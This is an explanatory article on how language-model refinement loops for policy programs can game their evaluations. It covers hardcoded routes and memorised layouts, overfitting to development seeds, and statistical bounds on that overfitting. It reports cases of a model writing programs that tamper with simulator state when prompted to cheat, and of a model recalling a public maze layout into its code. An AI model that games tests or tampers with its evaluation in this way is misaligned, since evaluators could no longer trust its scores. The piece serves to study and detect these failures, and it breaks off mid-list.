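# Specification gaming and hardcoding in policy code refined by language models

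## How a language model refines a policy program, and where gaming can enter

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a character in a game, picks its next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves such rules through trial and reward, researchers usually store the policy in the weights of a neural network. In a newer method, a large language model writes the policy as ordinary source code, a computer runs and scores the code, and the model receives the score and rewrites the code. The finished program runs without calling a language model. Because the score determines which version is kept, a version can also be kept for raising the score in a way its designers never wanted, for example by storing the answers to the few game maps used to test it. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

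### A small grid game

*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a game called DoorKey. An inner wall divides an 8-by-8 grid into a left chamber of 18 cells and a right chamber of 12. The agent starts on a random cell in the left chamber, which also contains a marker that serves as a key. Picking up this marker opens a door to the right chamber, where the agent must put a marker down on the goal. The agent can step forward, turn, pick up a marker and put one down. It senses only whether the cells ahead and to either side are clear and whether there is a marker on its own cell.

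The simulator is the software that holds the grid, carries out each action and gives the reward. An episode is one complete run of the game, and its return is the total reward collected. A perfect run of DoorKey has a return of 1.0. The seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random choices, so the same seed produces the same starting cell, key and goal. DoorKey has at most 18 × 18 × 12 = 3,888 such layouts. Liu and colleagues ran each program on 32 starting states and averaged the returns.

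A policy program for the first half of the game might begin like this:

```python
while not markersPresent():
    if frontIsClear():
        move()
    else:
        turnLeft()
pickMarker()
```

Anyone who reads code can see what this program does and what is wrong with it. The agent soon settles into circling the edge of the chamber, so it can miss a key in the middle and circle forever. A neural policy for the same game would pass the sensor readings through layers of weights to output an action, and no single weight would stand for "turn at the wall". Training would change all the weights in small steps over many episodes, whereas a language model can replace a program's whole strategy in one edit. It can also add things that a network has no ready place for, such as a table of coordinates or a command that accesses other software.

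Programs also run quickly. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program took 11.4 microseconds per action on the Atari game Pong, compared with 76.5 microseconds for a neural policy and 1.29 seconds for a language model that chose every move.

### The loop, step by step

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) includes its prompts along with its results, which makes that loop easy to follow. The paper uses two games, each with ten agents and episodes of 1,000 steps. In Gathering, the agents collect apples. In Cleanup, the apples regrow only while a river stays clean, and an agent loses some reward by cleaning it.

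Every request to the model opens with a fixed system prompt. It describes the game, lists the parts of the simulator's state that a program may read (the agents' positions, which apples are available, the map of walls) and names some helper functions, such as a shortest-path search. It asks for a Python function, `policy(env, agent_id)`, that returns one action as an integer, and it forbids imports and file access. It also includes a short working example that walks to the nearest apple. A second prompt asks for an initial policy that maximises reward per agent.

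The model returns its reasoning and a function. A syntax checker rejects code containing dangerous operations, such as opening files or reaching the network, and a smoke test runs the function for 50 steps to catch crashes. If either check fails, the software adds the error message to the prompt and queries the model again, up to three times. A function that passes both checks then controls all ten agents for full episodes on five seeds. The software averages the results and sends them to the model with the function's source code and a request for an improved version. Each run includes three such revisions. In Cleanup, the first functions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned a total reward of −1.01 per step. After three revisions, the total was 1.14 or 1.37 per step, depending on the kind of feedback.

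In symbols, each revision is

$$\pi_{k+1} = \mathcal{M}\big(p,\; q(\pi_k, \mathcal{F}_k)\big)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current program, $\mathcal{F}_k$ the feedback on it, $q$ the template that turns both into a prompt, $p$ the system prompt and $\mathcal{M}$ the language model. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. Whatever the loop learns, it writes into the program.

Two averages matter for everything that follows. Let $R(\pi, s)$ be the return of program $\pi$ on seed $s$ (in Gallego's games, the mean over the ten agents), let $S$ be the development seeds, whose results the model receives, and let $D$ be the distribution from which all episodes come. Then

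$$\hat{J}_S(\pi) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} R(\pi, s), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,[R(\pi, s)].$$

The designer cares about $J$ but can measure only averages like $\hat{J}_S$. If a program was written before the seeds were drawn, $\hat{J}_S$ is an unbiased estimate of its $J$. This is no longer guaranteed once results on $S$ are used to revise the program or choose which program to keep. In DoorKey, for example, a Python program that could see the whole grid might recognise the 32 test layouts, replay a stored route for each and do nothing on any other layout. Its $\hat{J}_S$ would be 1.0, but if all 3,888 layouts were equally likely, its $J$ would be about 0.008. Liu and colleagues' programs could hardly do this, because their restricted language has no variables or coordinates. Most later work uses general-purpose languages, which have both.

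Other loops have the same structure but differ in what the model revises and what the software keeps. Ahmed and colleagues always revise the latest program and store the best one separately. The separate copy is useful because 72% of 360 Atari episodes scored below the best program so far in the same run. *HuGo* (2026), on humanoid robots, prompts the model for a small edit to the current program rather than a new one, keeps a record of failed edits, and stops at 100% success or after three failed attempts in a row. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) grows a tree of candidate programs for text games and chooses which branch to refine next, for up to 256 rounds. More rounds give the model more chances to improve the program, but also more chances to fit it to the development episodes.

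### What the model receives between versions

The feedback determines how much a model can learn about particular episodes. Gallego's sparse setting returns only the program's code and the mean reward per agent. That mean averages fifty individual returns, from ten agents on five seeds, so it doesn't show which map went badly or where an apple grew. The model can still fit the five maps slowly by trial and error, because a constant that happens to suit them raises the average, and a later version may well keep it.

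Reward alone can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. In Cleanup, having too few cleaners can produce the same reward as having too many, but the two problems need opposite corrections. Gallego calls this feedback aliasing. The dense setting therefore adds four measures: efficiency (total reward per step), equality between agents, sustainability (how late in the episode agents still find apples) and peace (how many agents remain in play). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an efficiency of 2.75 in Cleanup with these measures, compared with 1.79 with reward alone. Because the measures are also averages, they help identify the kind of failure but don't describe any one map.

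The resulting code also differed. One program from the sparse setting let only four of the ten agents ever clean, each at its own fixed pollution level (0.15, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.45), while one from the dense setting sent more cleaners as pollution rose. Reading the code does not show whether those fixed levels would suit every map or just the five in the evaluation.

After each episode, Ahmed and colleagues give the model its program, the return and a full trace of every observation, action and reward in order. In one Pong run, the trace showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late because the program steered towards the ball's current position. The model changed the target to the ball's position five ticks ahead and cut the tolerance from 8 pixels to 4, and the score went from −8 to +18 in the next episode. Aiming ahead is a general rule about moving balls. But the trace also records the ball's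 position at every tick, and a model could in principle copy the moves that worked into the program and replay them, which would score well in any game that always unfolds the same way.

Some studies give the language model richer records. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) used a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself. The agent also worked from logs and video replays. In a second paper, *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) let coding agents restore complete snapshots of a survival game and try new code from the same moment. The policy program never receives the game's hidden state, but the agent that writes it can study the same world repeatedly.

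More detailed feedback does not always help. Liu and colleagues compared four levels of feedback on DoorKey: earlier programs alone, programs with their returns, a trace of the agent's behaviour, and that trace with the line of code running at the time. Gains levelled off within the first two of five rounds. They used a GPT-4 version from April 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do with a trace.

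A model is told the most about an environment when it is given the source code. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, show the model the reward code but not the rules for how the game changes state. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, let a coding agent read the environment's implementation. In FourRooms, a maze of four connected rooms, the code shows that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so a program that has found the opening can treat the rest of the wall as solid without checking it. Programs written with this knowledge needed an average of 28.4 actions per episode, compared with 34.4 for programs written without it, and both kinds always reached the goal.

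That is not cheating, because the one-opening rule holds for every FourRooms maze, whatever the seed. But a simulator's source can also contain the level generator, the reward code and any bugs, and an agent that has read it could exploit them. Zhang and colleagues limit this risk by giving the finished program only the ordinary observations and by using held-out seeds only for the final score, which the agent never sees. In their comparison, access to the source raised the score in eight of sixteen tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. However, these scores come from the development episodes on which the agents picked their final programs, so selection may have inflated the scores both with and without access.

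### What counts as gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their best-known example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and they count both the reward and the training environment as part of the specification.

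Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. Let $J_1$ be the average return under the measure in use, the proxy, and $J_2$ the average under the true objective. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose a homeowner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 on this proxy reward and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is allowed, such a reversal is impossible only when the proxy or the true reward is constant. Hackability, the possibility of such a reversal, is therefore nearly universal and does little to predict whether a particular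 search will end in a hack. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what a base policy earns. In a traffic task, the base policy might be typical human driving.

Both formal definitions apply to refinement loops, with $\hat{J}_S$ as the proxy and $J$ as the true objective, but they miss programs whose scores are inflated without any loss of true performance. For example, a model might add stored answers for the five development maps to a program with a sound general method. The program's true average need not fall, but its score would overstate that average and mislead anyone comparing it with a program that has no stored answers. For policy programs, the inflated score matters as much as lost performance.

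### Three ways in

Gaming can enter a refinement loop through the episodes, the simulator or the scorer. A program games the episodes when it stores or fits details specific to the development seeds. In this case, the simulator works properly and the score is correct for those seeds, but the score does not carry over to other seeds.

A policy can game a simulator by exploiting a fault in it or access that was left unprotected. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulated physics allowed. Policy programs can also tamper with the simulator if they have access to it. In Gallego's setup, `env` is the live simulator, and a model that Gallego had asked to cheat wrote programs that changed the game's state directly.

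The scorer is the code that turns behaviour into the number the loop maximises, and its formula often differs from the game's own reward. Lou and colleagues give a program 0 if it makes an illegal move and $0.5 + 0.5r$ otherwise, where $r$ is the game's reward between 0 and 1. This is a sensible way to reward partial progress, but a program that plays legally and loses every game still scores 0.5 without any skill at the game. The flipped Lego block also came from a wrong scoring formula, although the physics was sound.

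These routes need different tests. Testing on new seeds exposes a program that has memorised its maps, but not one that exploits a simulator bug present in every episode or a formula that gives too much reward everywhere, because that program collects the same unearned reward on each new seed.

Gaming also doesn't require any intent on the model's part. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards policies with a higher proxy score, which includes a loop that keeps its best-scoring program. If twenty programs each solve a random half of all maps, the chance that any given one solves all five development maps is 1 in 32, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does is about 47%. A designer who keeps the top scorer therefore has a nearly even chance of choosing a program that solves every development map but fails on about half of new maps. With 100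 development episodes, as in Zhang and colleagues' validation, a perfect score through this kind of luck is extremely unlikely.

Gallego found no evidence of reward hacking in the ordinary runs on Gathering and Cleanup. The attacks on the simulator came from a separate experiment in which Gallego prompted the model to produce them, so they don't show how often models cheat when nobody asks them to.

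## Hardcoding: stored routes, memorised layouts and tuned constants

Hardcoding means giving a program answers or constants that hold only for particular episodes or for one version of the environment. Storing information is a fault only if the information doesn't hold throughout the program's intended range, the set of conditions it is supposed to handle, which the designer has to specify. A chess program has to contain the rules of chess, and the FourRooms programs were right to rely on every inner wall having exactly one opening.

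To test for hardcoding, freeze the program, change something within the intended range and run it again. The change can be a new seed, a new layout or a different physical constant, such as the strength of gravity. A hardcoded program loses score because its stored values are now wrong. But any program may lose score if the new conditions are harder, so the test also needs a reference program $\rho$ that works out its actions from what it observes. If $J(\pi, c)$ is the average return of program $\pi$ under conditions $c$, and $c_0$ stands for the development conditions, then the loss that hardcoding might explain is

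$$\big[J(\pi, c_0) - J(\pi, c)\big] - \big[J(\rho, c_0) - J(\rho, c)\big].$$

### A stored route and a search

In the two mazes below, S is the start, G the goal and # a wall. Reaching the goal within six moves earns a return of 1, and anything else earns 0.

```
Maze A        Maze B
S . # .       S . # .
# . # .       . # # .
. . . .       . . . .
. # # G       . # # G
```

Suppose a language model develops two programs using maze A. One replays a list of moves. The other runs a breadth-first search, which examines every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The program then returns the first move of the shortest route.

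```python
ROUTE = ["right", "down", "down", "right", "right", "down"]

def stored(maze, position, step):
    return ROUTE[step]

def search(maze, position, step):
    queue, first_move = [position], {position: None}
    for cell in queue:
        if maze[cell] == "G":
            return first_move[cell]
        for move, neighbour in open_neighbours(maze, cell):
            if neighbour not in first_move:
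                first_move[neighbour] = first_move[cell] or move
                queue.append(neighbour)
```

Both programs score 1 on maze A, and repeated runs there would not tell them apart. Maze B differs only in the position of one wall, and it is no harder, because its shortest route is also six moves long. The search still scores 1 on maze B, but the stored program scores 0 because it takes one step right and then hits walls until its moves run out. With the search as the reference, the formula gives (1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1, which is the stored program's entire score on maze A.

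A third program could store the best move for each cell of maze A. It does look at where the agent is, so it copes with changes that defeat the list:

| Program | Maze A | Maze A, second move repeats the first | Maze A, new start in the bottom-left corner | Maze B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of moves | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best move for each cell | 1 | 1, if allowed an extra move | 1 | 0 |
| Breadth-first search | 1 | 1, if allowed an extra move | 1 | 1 |

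So one kind of change is not enough. A slip in timing exposes a stored sequence but leaves a stored map untouched.

If the task is only ever maze A, the per-cell table is a complete solution, so judging whether a program is hardcoded requires first defining the range of tasks it is meant to handle. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models write programs for 27 control tasks, five of which involve navigation on known maps. In one of these, Taxi, the walls never move but the passenger and the destination vary. A program can therefore reasonably store the walls, but a stored route for one passenger would fail on the next episode.

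### Why deterministic games reward stored routes

The Atari 2600 console gave its games no source of randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the standard research software for these games inherited that property. Each game started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. A sequence of actions that scored 400 once would score 400 every time, so a search could keep the part that worked and vary the rest without looking at the screen.

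Several of these researchers had built an algorithm called the Brute to do this. It stores every history of actions and observations it has seen in a tree. In a deterministic game, one visit to a branch is enough to learn its exact score. The Brute follows the best path found so far and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

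Machado and colleagues' remedy is called sticky actions. At each step, the game ignores the agent's new choice $a_t$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the action it carried out last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

They recommend $\varsigma = 0.25$. A new action then starts a third of a step late on average, which matters little to a policy that keeps reading the screen. They trained the Brute and DQN, a well-known neural method, for 50 million frames on five games with and without sticky actions, and averaged the scores over the last 100 episodes:

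| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions on, the Brute lost 96% of its Asterix score and 90% of its Space Invaders score, while DQN barely changed. The Brute also had to learn under sticky actions and found little worth storing, so these figures don't measure how well a finished route replays under noise. Hausknecht and Stone had earlier run something closer to the frozen-program test, which Machado and colleagues reproduce. Neural networks evolved in deterministic games did much worse under mild disturbances. Networks evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up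 better when disturbed.

Researchers had also tried varying only the start of the game, for example by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps. This stops a single stored route from working, but the game is still deterministic after the wait. If the wait is at most 30 steps, there are only 31 possible starts, and a program can store a route for each. In Freeway, the wait has no effect. Replacing some actions with random ones disturbs the whole episode, but it also hurts the performance of sound policies. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong hop can send the character off the edge of a pyramid.

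### The Montezuma's Revenge route

Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* contains a modern example of a stored route. Weng used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4 to write programs for 57 Atari games. Each game was run three times with each of two kinds of input (the screen or the console's memory), for 342 runs in all. No person gave hints during the runs. The prompt ruled out neural networks and reading the environment's source code, and it fixed the settings of every game, with sticky actions off.

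In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are rare, and reaching the first one takes a long series of well-timed jumps and climbs. An earlier attempt, which searched over game states, cut the character's distance to the key from 72 to 28 but scored no points. One of the unattended runs later scored 400 points. Its program plays back 86 macro-actions, each a short sequence of button presses, over 1,769 steps on seed 10001. Weng describes the execution as basically open-loop, meaning that the program follows a fixed schedule and hardly responds to what happens on screen.

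The route depends heavily on determinism, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each macro-action starts with a change of button. With sticky actions at 0.25, the chance that all 85 changes after the first take effect on time is $0.75^{85}$, or about 1 in 40 billion. The route's chance of success would be higher, because some late presses would do no harm, but the program has almost no means of recovering from one that does. The program is a sound recording of one successful episode, but it is hardcoded as a player of Montezuma's Revenge, and Weng warns against reading it as a general policy for the game.

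Neural policies can depend on exact timing too. OpenAI trained one on the same game from a single demonstration, and it scored 74,500. Its score fell to 10,000 with sticky actions and to 8,400 with 1% random actions, both still far more than 400.

Across all 57 games, using the better-scoring input for each, Weng's programs had a median score of 0.83, where 1 matches a human baseline. It is unknown how many of them would still work with sticky actions. Most Atari programs would probably lose less than the Montezuma route, because they already have to read the game at every step to aim at a target or catch a ball.

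### Facts and tuned numbers in Breakout

Weng's Breakout program reads the positions of the ball and paddle, predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. An early version stopped scoring at 387 points. The paddle never missed, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that touched no more bricks. Codex found the loop in a video and the last few dozen steps of the trace. It added a rule that shifts the paddle's target when no reward has arrived for a long time, and the score rose to 507. Better handling of fast, low balls raised the score to 839, and a set of late-game rules raised it to 864, the maximum.

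The final code is full of numbers, and a condition such as "score at least 432" looks suspicious at first sight. They have quite different origins:

| Constant | Use in the program | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 432 points | Turns on the late-game rules | Fact: the score for clearing the first of two walls, half of 864 |
| Height of 170 | Applies a paddle correction only when the ball is low | Screen geometry, with a chosen cut-off |
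| 2 pixels | Allows for the one-step delay between an action and the paddle's position | Real delay, tuned size |
| 8 steps | Fades out the shifted target as the ball nears the paddle | Tuned |
| 1,024 steps | Waiting time without reward before shifting the target | Tuned |
| 256 steps | Interval for switching between shifts | Tuned |
| 12 pixels | Size of the largest shift | Tuned |

The number 432 holds in every game of Breakout, but Codex's next step suggests that at least one of the late-game rules, the fading rule, did not need it. Codex rewrote the program to read the screen instead of the console's memory, and this version scored 310 and then 428. It reached 864 after Codex lowered the threshold so that the fading rule applied throughout the game.

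The tuned numbers are harder to judge. Any ball that repeats its path needs a nudge, so the idea is general, but a 12-pixel nudge after 1,024 steps might suit some loops and miss others. Round values like these suggest coarse choices, which have less room to fit the details of a particular episode than a constant with seven decimal places. The memory-reading version scored 864 in all three episodes, but that is good evidence only to the extent that the episodes differed. A stronger check would enable sticky actions, so that the ball met the paddle in new ways, and vary each tuned number to see which ones affect the score. A new paddle width would probably also break the program, but standard Breakout doesn't vary the width, so that failure would be outside the program's intended range.

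Tuning of this kind is common. Zheng and colleagues found that 48% of edits changed only a program's numbers and not its structure. When such an edit improved on the best development score, it typically contributed 1.44% of the run's total gain, compared with 9.28% for a structural edit. Most single adjustments can therefore inflate a score only slightly, although a run can accumulate many of them, and choosing them on a few seeds introduces a separate bias. A structural edit can hardcode much more at once, for example by adding a table of stored moves.

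### Changing the physics or the team

The third kind of change in the test is to physical constants. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, had coding agents write controllers for jets, heaters and other devices in simulated fluids. They then tested some controllers on harder versions of the same problem, first unchanged and then with further search.

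One controller used jets to reduce drag on a cylinder at a Reynolds number (the ratio of a flow's inertial to viscous forces) of 100. When the Reynolds number was 250, the frozen controller scored −0.6180, and further search raised this to 0.2433. Another controller ran heaters under a layer of fluid. When the Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly heating drives the fluid, rose fivefold, the frozen controller still scored 0.4971, and adaptation raised this to 0.6937. The published controllers for the two heating problems use the same rule and differ only in a smoothing factor, which is 0 in the easier case and 0.3 in the harder one. The heating rule carried over well. The cylinder controller did not, but its test also changed the simulation's resolution, so the higher Reynolds number may not explain the whole loss.

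A third controller used five jets to steady a thin falling film of liquid. It measured the shape of each passing wave and responded 11 steps later, roughly the time the wave took to travel from the sensor to the jet. When the researchers doubled the number of jets, further search changed the delay to 8 steps, the gain from 0.3475 to 0.28, the smoothing from 0.84 to 0.90 and the scaling from one jet to the next from 0.95 to 1.03. The original constants, including the delay, seem to have been tuned to the five-jet arrangement as well as to the physics of the film.

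Garnier and colleagues treat these as transfers to new tasks, and on that reading the original constants are legitimate specialisation. If an engineer had asked for one controller to cover Reynolds numbers from 100 to 250, the same cylinder program would have failed.

The cleaning program that Gallego obtained with reward-only feedback is a borderline case for similar reasons. It ties its four pollution thresholds to agents 0, 1, 5 and 6, and no other agent ever cleans. Using agent numbers is reasonable because all ten agents run the same code and might otherwise all go to clean at once. The prompt also states how many agents there are.

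With five agents, numbered 0 to 4, only agents 0 and 1 would ever clean. A team of twenty would still have only four cleaners, the same number as a team of ten. The program therefore depends on having about ten agents, which is legitimate if it is only meant for teams of that size. A program for the apple-gathering game in the same study avoids this dependence. It also assigns work by agent number, but it divides the map's width by the number of agents to give each one a strip of ground, so the strips adjust to a new map or team size.

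### Layouts recalled from training data

A program can also contain answers that the language model learned before the refinement loop began. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found an example while testing their method, PromptPO. In each round, Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes ten candidate programs, and the best one goes back to the model with its results. Many of the test environments are public, so the model had probably seen their documentation during training. The researchers therefore blocked internet access and had a language model search the finished programs for signs of public solutions or privileged information.

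The audit found that one program for Point Maze contained the default layout of the Point Maze Large environment, which the model had recalled from the public documentation without looking it up. In Point Maze, the agent pushes a ball through a maze and receives a reward of 1 only at the goal. It observes the ball's position and velocity, the goal's position and whether the ball has arrived, but not the walls.

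New seeds would not have exposed this if they all used the same default map. The program could still have succeeded at its task, since the recalled map was correct. But relying on recall defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to test whether the method could explore an unfamiliar maze. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill replaced the default with a new 10-by-9 map. PromptPO still matched the best conventional method on the new map and improved over several rounds of feedback, as one would expect if the model had to learn the maze from its attempts.

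The model cannot recall the layout of the custom map, but it can still store what it learns about the new walls in the program. This is hard to avoid in this environment because the program never observes the walls. A neural policy trained on one maze also stores the layout, in its weights. To test for a general maze solver, the researchers would have to let the program observe the walls and then change them.

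Their other new environment, NoiseWorld, comes closer to that. It consists of randomly generated 10-by-10 boards on which some cells are walls, some hold the agent in place or send it back to the start, and some end the episode with a penalty of 1,000. The program observes the board, but the prompt does not explain the cell types. The resulting programs ran planning algorithms such as Dijkstra's, a relative of breadth-first search that allows for steps of unequal weight, and replanned at every move. Such a program could take a new board as input, provided its estimates of how each cell type behaves still held. PromptPO solved three of the five boards. On the other two, the agent had to visit two special cells in order before it could earn the reward at the goal, and both PromptPO and the conventional methods failed.

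Recall is a problem when the recalled material is tied to one instance, as the copied maze was. Dijkstra's algorithm also came from training data, but it works on any board. In *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?* (2026, web version), Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill expect the problem to grow as more solutions appear online, so they recommend randomly generated environments. An audit can show that a model recalled a layout, but not how many other copied details the audit missed.

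### Do simplification and regression tests prevent hardcoding?

Weng accepts that code can overfit to seeds, details of the environment or loopholes in tests, but argues that simplification, regression checks and evaluation on several seeds can limit this, as regularisation does for neural networks. A regression check tests whether a new version can still do what earlier versions could.

The best support comes from a program for Battle, a scenario in the first-person shooting game VizDoom. Early versions used the map, hidden information about objects and branches written for particular seeds. The final version drops all of these and relies on the screen and public variables such as health and ammunition. It averaged 557 over ten seeds, with a lowest score of 440. Codex also ran ten seeds at a time while developing the program, so the average fairly measures performance on new episodes only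 if the final seeds were new.

Evaluation on several seeds also corrected a smaller error. The best result in the search log for a simulated four-legged robot was 6,146, from a single episode. When Weng ran the program for five episodes, the mean was 6,006 and the highest result was 6,146.

The Montezuma route is evidence against the claim, because it came from a batch in which the agent had to simplify the code after each new best score, then run a regression check to confirm that the score had not dropped. A stored route passes this check easily, since it earns the same score each time the same episode is run. The check would even have rejected replacing the route with a more general player that scored 300. Simplification did not help either, because a list of 86 macro-actions is already short compared with any program that could play the game.

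Garnier and colleagues used a stricter procedure. Their agents simplified controllers by removing parts and measuring the effect, then tested the resulting controllers on held-out seeds, longer episodes or altered environments. The cylinder controller stayed stable for 400 steps, although its original episodes had lasted only 80. One of the two neural policies it was compared with lost stability soon after step 80.

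Even so, two of the thirteen tasks ended with fixed schedules. The controller for mixing a fluid switches between two wall movements every 42 steps, and the one for a vibrating cylinder follows a curve through 18 stored values. These schedules may work well where every episode unfolds in nearly the same way, but neither controller uses measurements of the flow, so they could not respond to a disturbance.

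Removing parts of a program does not reliably expose hardcoding either. In a turbulent-flow controller, removing the step that normalises the sensor readings cut the score to between 0.02 and 0.05, which showed that the step was needed. Deleting the route from the Montezuma program would also sharply lower its score. This would show that the program depends on the route, but it would not show whether the route works in any other episode.

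## Overfitting the evaluation episodes

Evaluation overfitting occurs when a program's score on the development seeds, $\hat{J}_S$, exceeds its true average $J$ because the loop used those seeds to choose or revise the program. This can happen even if the code contains no stored route, no copied map and no condition that singles out an episode. For example, "pass obstacles on the left" is a general rule, but if the loop kept it because left happened to be the better side in four of five development mazes, part of the program's score comes from luck and won't carry over to new mazes.

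### Choosing the luckiest of many programs

Among twenty programs that each truly succeed in half of all episodes, the chance that at least one is perfect on five seeds was about 47%. With 50 such programs and independent results, each still has a 31 in 32 chance of falling short, and the chance that at least one is perfect rises to

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{50} \approx 0.80.$$

Using 100 seeds makes a perfect score through luck very unlikely. The winner's score still tends to overstate its performance, because choosing the highest of 50 noisy scores favors policies whose scores were raised by chance.

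How wrong can the winner's score be? For a single program fixed before the seeds were drawn, with returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average over $n$ independent seeds exceeds the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $K$ fixed programs, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most $K$ times as large:

$$\Pr\big[\exists k:\ \hat{J}_S(\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) > \varepsilon\big] \le K e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

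Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use the two-sided version, which has an extra factor of 2, for the leaderboards of machine learning contests. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin that covers all $K$ programs at once, including whichever one wins. For 50 programs that each truly succeed half the time:

| Development seeds | Chance that some program is perfect | Average score of the winner | Guaranteed margin |
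|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 96% | 83 points |
| 20 | 0.005% | 75% | 42 points |
| 100 | practically 0 | 61% | 19 points |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 54% | 6 points |

The number of programs matters much less than the number of seeds. With 100 seeds, going from 50 programs to 5,000 widens the margin only from 19 points to 24. Successive versions of one program also tend to win and lose on the same seeds, so the best of 50 versions usually gains less from luck than the best of 50 unrelated programs.

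Real candidates differ in quality, so a winner is usually partly good and partly lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the split for candidates tested on a fresh set of items. Let $s$ be the spread (standard deviation) of the candidates' true quality and $e$ the noise in each one's score. In the simplest case, where the noise is independent, the best-scoring of $K$ candidates overstates its true quality on average by

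$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average height of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. If four programs truly differ by about 3 points and the noise is 10 points, the winner's score is on average 9.9 points too high. Sixteen times as many episodes would cut the noise to 2.5 points and the overstatement to 1.6. The curse is therefore worst late in a run, when the candidates are all about equally good and noise decides between them.

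### Why revision is worse than selection

The Hoeffding calculation requires a list of programs fixed before any of them is scored. In a refinement loop, each program after the first depends on the scores of earlier ones. The loop can therefore combine, in one program, many small changes that scored well by chance.

Suppose a navigation program wins half of its episodes and contains 50 tie-breaking rules, such as which side of a pillar to pass when both routes look equally long. None of the rules affects the average win rate, but each decides the outcome on a different two of the 100 development seeds, where one setting wins and the other loses. The loop flips one rule at a time and keeps the better setting, which wins an average of 1.5 of the rule's two seeds, while a random setting would win one. After 50 such tests the program scores about 75% on the development seeds, compared with 61%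 for the best of 50 separate programs, but its true average is still 50%. In the code, each rule looks like a harmless convention, and no line refers to a seed.

Blum and Hardt describe a stronger version of this as an attack on contests in which entrants predict hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits $k$ random lists of answers, discards those that score worse than chance, and takes a majority vote of the rest for each label. The final list beats chance by order $\sqrt{k/n}$ on the $n$ labels used for the leaderboard, while the best single list would beat it by only about $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 labels, and the final list did no better than chance on 8,000 other labels.

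To bound the damage, count every program that the loop could have produced. Suppose the reviser is deterministic, so that the same feedback always leads to the same next program, and suppose each round returns $b$ bits. The first program is fixed. After one round there are $2^b$ possible second programs, after two rounds $2^{2b}$ possible third programs, and after $K$ rounds about $2^{bK}$. The whole tree exists before anyone draws the seeds, because the seeds only determine which branch the loop follows. So Hoeffding's inequality applies to every program in the tree, and the margin at confidence $1-\delta$ becomes

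$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{(bK+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The argument still holds when a language model samples its output at random, because one can imagine fixing its random numbers in advance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general rule behind it. If earlier steps of an analysis released at most $k$ bits about the data, the chance that a later step goes wrong grows by a factor of at most $2^k$. The rule holds whatever the analyst's methods or motives.

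For 50 rounds on 100 seeds, the margin depends heavily on the feedback:

- A fixed list of 50 programs, with no feedback, has a margin of 19 points.
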